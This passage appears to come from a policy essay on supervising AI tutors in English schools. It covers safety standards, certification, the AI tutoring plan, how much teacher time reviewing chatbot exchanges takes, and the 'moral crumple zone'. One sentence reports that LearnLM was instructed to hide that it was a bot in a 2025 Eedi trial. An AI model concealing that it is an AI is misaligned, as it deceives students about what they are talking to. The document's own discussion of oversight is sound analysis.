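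But the standards' examples of this behaviour are all student actions, such as clicking to reveal a solution or pasting text into an answer box. A supplier could count all of these and still miss a chatbot that gives away the method in its first hint. The standards also call for regular reports, but don't specify that a teacher should see the figures during the lesson, when they could still step in.

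**Emotional and social development.** Products should not imply that they are people or try to form personal relationships with students. LearnLM's instructions to hide that it was a bot in the 2025 Eedi trial would be hard to reconcile with this. Products should also have time limits that students can't bypass. When a student reaches a hard limit, the software ends the session until a teacher or administrator resets it, and teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. Cognitive Tutor kept no such record. Entering reasons could be a nuisance. If thirty students start together and the software doesn't allow one override for the whole class, a teacher who wants ten more minutes will have to enter a reason thirty times.

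Teachers should receive reports on how much personal or emotional information each student shares, without seeing the messages themselves. This protects privacy, but the teacher gets a judgement without the evidence behind it, which is what Lumilo's teachers objected to. The sensible arrangement is for the safeguarding lead to read the relevant messages and then ask the teacher, who may know that the student has just been writing a story about a bereavement.

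**Mental health.** Products should detect signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, references to conditions such as depression, sudden increases in night-time use, and repeated refusal to end a session. Many students who are in no danger will show one of these signs, so schools should expect false alarms. The standards allow for this with graded responses, from a link to a support page to an alert to the safeguarding lead.

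The government now wants to check products against safety requirements itself. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that ministers opened a consultation on 10 November about a certification scheme run by the department, and that suppliers may be legally required to take part if too few join. The proposal followed a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, that found recurring compliance gaps. Another reason, the education minister Paul Waugh says in Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), is that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe.

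### AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils

England's plan for AI tutoring will be an early test of these standards. The government announced the plan in January in a press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, and promised schools the tools by the end of 2027. It argues for the plan on grounds of fairness, saying that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by about five months and that wealthier families are far more likely to get it. The tools are meant to complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it.

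In April, the government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop AI tutors in English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages for pupils aged 13 to 15, in Years 9 and 10 (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). The tools must meet the product safety standards. Computer Weekly reported in June that six UK companies had been chosen (*Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026).

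Under the April announcement, teachers help design the tools, supervise their testing in schools, and receive information about pupils' progress and difficulties. But the announcement doesn't define supervision, which could mean sitting with five pupils and reading their screens, or teaching half the class while the other half uses the tutor in a corridor.

The government also expects the tools to let teachers give more attention to pupils who might fall behind. This is a reasonable hope, since Schofield's team saw it happen with a geometry tutor in the 1980s. But reading chats and answering alerts takes time away from those pupils, and a school that plans for both can easily count the same teacher time twice.

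Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that human tutors also worry that the tools will lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. The tutors have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the question of who will oversee the tools still needs an answer.

The government's intentions have also become less clear. The certification proposals of 10 November covered AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). A week later, Tes published *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the minister meant general-purpose chatbots, but an AI tutor that writes its own replies is also a chatbot, so schools will need to know which tools the minister's statement covers.

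### Six hundred exchanges in fifty minutes

Suppose 30 students each send a chatbot 20 messages during a 50-minute lesson, and it replies to every one. That makes 600 exchanges, or one every five seconds. If their teacher needs ten seconds to read each exchange, reading them all would take 100 minutes, twice the length of the lesson.

Suppose that six of the 600 replies are bad enough that the teacher would want to correct them. Suppose also that the software flags 12 exchanges, including four of the six with bad replies, and that the teacher spends half a minute on each flag to see what led up to it. The table compares three ways of looking for the bad replies.

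| What the teacher reads | Exchanges | Time | Bad replies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 100 minutes | 6 |
| A random tenth | 60 | 10 minutes | 0.6 on average |
| Only what the software flags | 12 | 6 minutes | 4 |

Reading replies at random during the lesson protects students poorly. The teacher spends a fifth of the lesson on it and still has slightly more than a 50% chance of missing all six bad replies. Flags are much more efficient if they are this accurate, but a school can't tell whether they are from the flags alone.

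Random reading is more useful after school, as a check on what the flags miss. One member of staff could spend an hour each month reading 360 unflagged exchanges from across the school. If all of them were fine, the rate of bad replies among unflagged exchanges would very likely be below 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean about six bad replies among the roughly 590 unflagged exchanges in each lesson, so finding none in the sample would not prove that the software was catching most of them. To show that, the school would need a larger sample or results from the supplier's own testing.

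The teacher can be in charge of this lesson only if the flags arrive while the student is still working and include the relevant messages. The teacher also needs about six minutes to check 12 flags at half a minute each, a button that pauses one student's chatbot, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad reply. If the software flagged 60 exchanges, the checks would take 30 minutes, and the teacher would have to ignore some flags or stop teaching.

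### Responsibility without the means to act

Suppose one of the unflagged replies upsets a student, and the school's policy names the class teacher as the person overseeing the chatbot. The log shows that the reply was available on the teacher's screen at 10:42. The teacher had five seconds for it and was helping someone else at the time, but an investigator can spend an hour on that one exchange. Records kept for accountability therefore make it easy to conclude that the teacher should have noticed the reply.

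The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. A rule that requires human oversight can make this worse if a supplier or school believes it has met its duty once it has named an overseer.

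The rules should prevent much of this if they are properly applied. The AI Act requires suppliers to make oversight possible and deployers to support the people who do it, and the English standards are addressed mainly to suppliers. A school that assigns a teacher 600 exchanges to review but no time to do it has arguably failed in its own duty. But the EU's duties aren't in force yet, and someone has to check that suppliers do what they claim, which a class teacher is in no position to do. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argues that existing certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, and that there is little independent checking of how systems behave.

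Schools are already asking for more help. English schools have had a statutory duty to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring since 2016. SAFEcic's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* argues that they need "more help and support, not just more expectations". Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard in September that school leaders were struggling to respond to the growth of AI.

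The government recommends that all staff take *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), a training module on the main risks and how to reduce them. It has also hired a consultancy to write national standards for how teachers should use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined examples of what the product safety standards would mean in practice. General training is worth having, but it can't cover what a particular product's alerts mean or how often they are wrong, so the supplier has to provide that information.

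Schools could also write down what the teacher is responsible for. A teacher might agree to respond to flags during the lesson, while the safeguarding lead handles alerts at other times and the supplier answers for replies that its software failed to flag. Teachers could then see before the lesson whether they can do what is asked of them, though this would not settle every dispute.

England's certification scheme could test whether teachers can supervise these products. Certifiers could borrow the replay method from the Lumilo research and play back thirty recorded chats with a few bad replies added. They would then count how many of the bad replies an ordinary teacher catches while also answering questions from the class. If most teachers miss most of them, the supplier should have to improve the alerts before schools rely on a teacher to supervise the product.
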